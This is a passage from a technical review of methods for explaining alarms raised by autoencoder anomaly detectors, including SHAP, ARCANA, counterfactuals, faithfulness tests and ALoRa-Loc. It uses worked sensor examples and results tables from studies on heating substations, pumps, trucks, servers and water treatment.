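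Another test replaced the worst-reconstructed feature and the features that explained it in 400 anomalies from each of two data sets. On credit card transactions, replacing these features with average values lowered the mean anomaly score from 0.0252 to 0.0173. Replacing a random set of features lowered it almost as much, to 0.0181.

On network traffic, the same procedure raised the score from 0.0005 to 0.0006, perhaps because the averages broke relations between features. Using the autoencoder's reconstructed values instead of averages lowered the score to 0.0003, compared with 0.0004 for random features.

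Takeishi raises a related objection to the version of SHAP used here, which treats the inputs as independent even though autoencoders detect faults largely because the inputs depend on each other.

### Searching for the smallest correction

ARCANA, a method designed for autoencoders, looks for a small correction to the readings that would let the network rebuild them well. It assumes that a fault affects only a few channels. For a window $x$, it searches for the corrected window $x_{\mathrm{corr}}$ that minimises

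$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x_{\mathrm{corr}} - \mathrm{AE}(x_{\mathrm{corr}})\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert x_{\mathrm{corr}} - x\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error that remains after the correction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the changes, which favours leaving most readings unchanged. The factor $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The channels with the largest corrections are the suspected sources of the anomaly.

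In the two-sensor example, lowering sensor 1 gives exactly the same loss as raising sensor 2 by the same amount, so ARCANA's result depends on where the search starts. A search that starts from the reconstruction errors, as in the study described below, would tend to change the healthy sensor.

A third sensor that also reads 20 degrees would break the tie. Correcting sensor 1 alone would take half as much total change as correcting the other two, so ARCANA would identify sensor 1, even if the healthy sensors had larger raw errors. But if two of the three sensors drifted together, the smallest correction would change the healthy one.

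Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, applied ARCANA to real faults. Their data come from 93 substations that deliver heat to buildings, with readings every ten minutes and faults confirmed in service reports. Their autoencoder has no attention. They set $\alpha$ to 0.8, averaged the absolute corrections over the anomaly period, and gave the operator the three channels with the largest averages.

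The detector version that Roelofs and colleagues preferred caught 60 percent of the faults before a customer reported them, on average 3.9 days ahead. These figures don't measure how well ARCANA explained the alarms. The researchers illustrate its explanations with three cases.

| Complaint | Cause | Channel that ARCANA ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| No hot water | Controller set to night mode | Target temperature for hot water |
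| Too little heat | Defective pressure regulator | Flow from the heating network |
| No heat | Faulty pump for the storage tank | Temperature at the top of the tank |

In the first case, the channel recorded the error itself, a drop in the target temperature from 65 to 10 degrees. In the other two, the broken part had no sensor, so ARCANA could only identify an effect of the fault. The operator would need to know that flow repeatedly dropping to zero suggests a failing regulator.

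All three results are plausible, but three selected cases don't show how often ARCANA is right. The data set has 73 documented faults, enough for a larger test. Roelofs and colleagues also did not compare ARCANA with a ranking by raw error, which might well have found a 55-degree drop too.

### Counterfactual explanations

ARCANA's corrected window is a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the input that would not have raised the alarm. Srinivasan, Singapura Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, argue that changing every channel makes such an explanation less useful because it spreads the relevant information over many signals. ARCANA avoids this by penalizing changes, while their method chooses beforehand which channels to change.

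It selects channels whose errors stay high through almost the whole window, then lowers the anomaly score $s$ by gradient descent:

$$x' \leftarrow x' - \eta\, m \odot \nabla s(x')$$

The mask $m$ is one for the selected channels and zero for the others, so only the selected readings change. The factor $\eta$ sets the size of each step.

The method was tested with convolutional autoencoders on a water-pump test rig with 8 signals and on a truck with 11. It was compared with changing all the channels and with presenting the autoencoder's reconstruction as the counterfactual.

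| Data | Explanation | Alarms silenced | Channels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Reconstruction | 100% | 100% |
| Pump | Counterfactual, all channels | 72% | 100% |
| Pump | Counterfactual, selected channels | 67% | 16% |
| Truck | Reconstruction | 100% | 100% |
| Truck | Counterfactual, all channels | 93% | 99% |
| Truck | Counterfactual, selected channels | 99% | 17% |

Changing one or two channels was usually enough to stop the detector from flagging an anomaly. In one truck fault, a signal went flat even though it normally had a correlation of 0.99 with another signal. The counterfactual restored the correlation to 0.93, which would show an engineer what the detector would have classified as normal.

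However, the method can stop an alarm by changing the wrong channel. In the two-sensor example, it would select sensor 2, which is healthy but has a much larger error, and raise its reading until the alarm stopped. This result would still score well on both measures in the table. Srinivasan and colleagues show two convincing examples but do not count how often the selected channels were the faulty ones.

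Counterfactuals can also help explain false alarms. On the pump data, 1,573 of the 4,361 alarms were false, and the method silenced 68 percent of these, the same proportion as for real faults.

### Replacing the highlighted parts of a recording

The replacement test in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* used recordings of an industrial wood planer, including faults such as broken and stuck boards. The network converts ten seconds of sound into an image of frequencies over time and rebuilds it with convolutional and self-attention layers.

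The researchers trained a standard version and a masked version. In masked training, they hid 30 percent of each image in small patches, and the network learned to rebuild the hidden parts from the rest. The masked version received the whole image during fault detection.

They explained the errors of both networks with six methods. The simplest is the error map, which shows the squared error at each point. Saliency maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and GradSHAP all use gradients of the error with respect to the input. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer of the encoder and gives a coarser map. None of the six methods uses the network's attention weights.

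| Measure | Standard | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve, main run | 0.916 | 0.902 |
| Area under the ROC curve, five seeds | 0.885 ± 0.032 | 0.864 ± 0.048 |
| Best agreement with human labels (F-score) | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Masking reduced detection by about 0.02 on average, less than the variation between random seeds. The size of the drop depended on the mask. The main run used the best of ten mask settings, and the area under the curve fell as low as 0.57 with larger patches.

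The agreement scores come from 46 recordings in which people had marked the abnormal sounds. They are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result across all six methods and several thresholds.

For the test of faithfulness, let $X_1$ be the original recording, $\hat{X}_1$ its reconstruction and $M$ a mask of the highlighted parts. The researchers created a new input $X_2$, ran the network on it to obtain $\hat{X}_2$, and calculated how far the error had fallen:

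$$X_2 = M\hat{X}_1 + (1-M)X_1, \qquad FF = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Error}(\hat{X}_2, X_2)}{\mathrm{Error}(\hat{X}_1, X_1)},\; 0\right)$$

The masked network scored higher than the standard one for every explanation method and threshold. Its error map was the most faithful when only the most anomalous few percent of the recording were highlighted. Grad-CAM did worst overall.

This test favors error maps over the other methods. If the reconstruction barely changes after the replacement, $FF$ is the share of the original error that lay in the highlighted parts, and an error map by definition highlights the parts with the most error. This advantage doesn't explain why the masked network did better than the standard one with every method, though the test would also favor a network whose errors are concentrated in fewer places.

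In the two-sensor example, replacing the healthy sensor's reading with its rebuilt value of 28 lowers the anomaly score from 68 to 2.72, so $FF$ is 0.96. Replacing the faulty sensor's reading gives an $FF$ of only 0.36. By this test, the healthy sensor is the better explanation, even though repairing it would not help.

### Following each channel through a self-attention network

*Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization* presents ALoRa-Loc, a method closer to attention. As described earlier, ALoRa-Loc multiplies reconstruction errors by fixed coefficients called contribution weights.

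To calculate these weights, the method multiplies the network's learned matrices in the order in which the data pass through them. The contribution of channel $i$ to latent feature $j$ is

$$E_{ij} = \sum_k \Big(\sum_l w_{i,l}^{(k)}\Big)\, b_{kj}, \qquad B = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(W^{(V,\ell)} + I\big)$$

Here $w_{i,l}^{(k)}$ are the weights of the convolution that first combines the channels, with $l$ running over neighbouring time steps. $W^{(V,\ell)}$ is the matrix that produces the values in attention layer $\ell$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection around that layer. The numbers $b_{kj}$ are the entries of $B$. The output layer, with weights $w_{kj}^{\mathrm{out}}$, completes the path to rebuilt channel $j$:

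$$C_{ij} = \sum_k E_{ik}\, w_{kj}^{\mathrm{out}}$$

The paper leaves out the attention weights because, along any one route through the layers, they are the same for every feature.

The formula is exact when every channel is constant throughout the window and the network has no activation functions. Attention weights sum to one, so averaging a constant over time leaves it unchanged. $C_{ij}$ is then how much rebuilt channel $j$ rises when channel $i$ rises by one unit for the whole window. The effect of a brief spike also depends on how much attention the spike receives, which $C_{ij}$ does not include.

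Unlike a raw attention map of this network, the contribution weights relate channels to each other, but they stay the same for every window and cannot show when a fault occurred. To explain a particular alarm, ALoRa-Loc combines them with the reconstruction errors at time $t$:

$$\mathrm{LAS}_t^{(i)} = \sum_j C_{ij}\,\big(y_t^{(j)} - \hat{y}_t^{(j)}\big)^2$$

Channel $i$ receives a high score if it contributes strongly to channels that the network has rebuilt badly.

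For the paper's two-series simulation, the researchers fixed the value matrices of a two-layer network and its output matrix. Without skip connections, these matrices give

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.7 \\ 0.8 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & 0.25 \\ 0.35 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that both series normally average zero and that a long disturbance adds 10 to the first. The rebuilt series then rise by 6.5 and 2.5. Ignoring noise, the squared errors are $3.5^2 = 12.25$ for the disturbed series and $2.5^2 = 6.25$ for the other. The localisation scores are about 9.5 and 9.0. Both measures are higher for the disturbed series, but the gap is wider for the raw errors. The simulation therefore shows that errors spread between series, but not that the contribution weights help to locate their source.

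The contribution weights explain the reconstruction. The localisation score also takes the errors into account, but it includes only each input's effect through the network and omits the direct term in the gradient of the anomaly score. In the earlier example, the network rebuilds torque exactly and rebuilds speed as half the torque. The speed sensor contributes to neither rebuilt channel, so its localisation score is zero even when it is the faulty sensor. ALoRa-Loc would point to torque, as the attention weights did. Skip connections should make such an extreme case less likely, because they carry each channel's own readings past the attention layers.

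Fixed weights can also favour the channels on which the network relies most. In the two-sensor example, the localisation scores are 54.4 for sensor 1 and 13.6 for sensor 2, which correctly ranks the faulty sensor first. But if sensor 2 were reading 10 degrees too high instead, the squared errors and localisation scores would be the same, so ALoRa-Loc would still rank sensor 1 first, even though it was healthy.

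On real data, ALoRa-Loc did better than most alternatives. The table adds two methods and a third data set, MSDS (measurements from a cloud computing testbed), to the earlier comparison with SARAD. It again shows the share of faulty channels each method found.

| Method | SMD (servers) | MSDS (cloud) | SWaT (water treatment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALoRa-Loc | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.042 |
| SARAD, ranking by reconstruction error | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.030 |
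| DAEMON, using integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.020 |
| AERCA, looking for causal relations | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.013 |

AERCA was slightly better on MSDS. On SWaT, which has 51 channels, random guessing would find at least 2 percent of the faulty channels, so no method was of much practical use. ALoRa-Loc's lead on SMD disappears when the methods identify channels for a whole anomaly instead of for each time step. It then scores 0.60, and SARAD scores 0.61.

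Ranking channels by raw error in the same network would show how much the contribution weights help. The paper describes this version but reports no results for it.

### Faults that the autoencoder rebuilds well

Every method in this section works only if the fault causes a reconstruction error. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* notes that autoencoders can also reconstruct anomalies, citing a 2025 paper by Bouman and Heskes, *Autoencoders for anomaly detection are unreliable*.

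In the two-sensor network, for example, a shared electronic fault could make both sensors read 400 degrees. The network would rebuild each reading as $0.8 \times 400 + 0.2 \times 400 = 400$. The score would be zero because the network has learned that the sensors should agree, but not which temperatures are possible.

If an autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly, there is no error to rank or divide among the inputs, and ARCANA and the counterfactual method have nothing to correct. ALoRa-Loc multiplies its contribution weights by zero. ALoRa's detector also gives an anomaly score of zero, because it multiplies the reconstruction error by the rank of the attention matrix.

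Attention weights don't depend on the error, so they might still change during such a fault. But designers would have to show that the change reliably indicates a fault. A simple limit on each sensor's readings would catch this fault more easily.

If one fault raises the anomaly score while the network reconstructs a second fault accurately, the explanation will omit the second. Hiding part of the input, as LEAP does, may reduce this problem.

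### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What it explains | Does it need attention? | Best test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-channel error (Holly and colleagues) | Where the error is | No | Consistent results in one cooling system, not checked against known causes |
| Shapley values of the error (Takeishi) | How the score divides among the inputs | No | Ranked the altered feature first in 48% of trials, against 32% for raw error |
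| SHAP for badly rebuilt features (*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*) | Why the network expected a different value | No | Found the broken relation in all 5,000 artificial anomalies |
| ARCANA (Roelofs and colleagues) | Which small correction would reduce the error | No | Plausible results for three real faults |
| Counterfactuals (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Which change would silence the alarm | No | Silenced 67% of alarms on a pump and 99% on a truck |
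| Error map of a masked autoencoder (*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*) | Where the error is | No | Most faithful of six methods when highlighting small parts of a recording |
| ALoRa-Loc (*Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization*) | Which inputs contribute to the badly rebuilt channels | Designed for self-attention networks, but does not use the attention weights | Found 56% of faulty channels on servers, 30% in a cloud testbed and 4% in water treatment |
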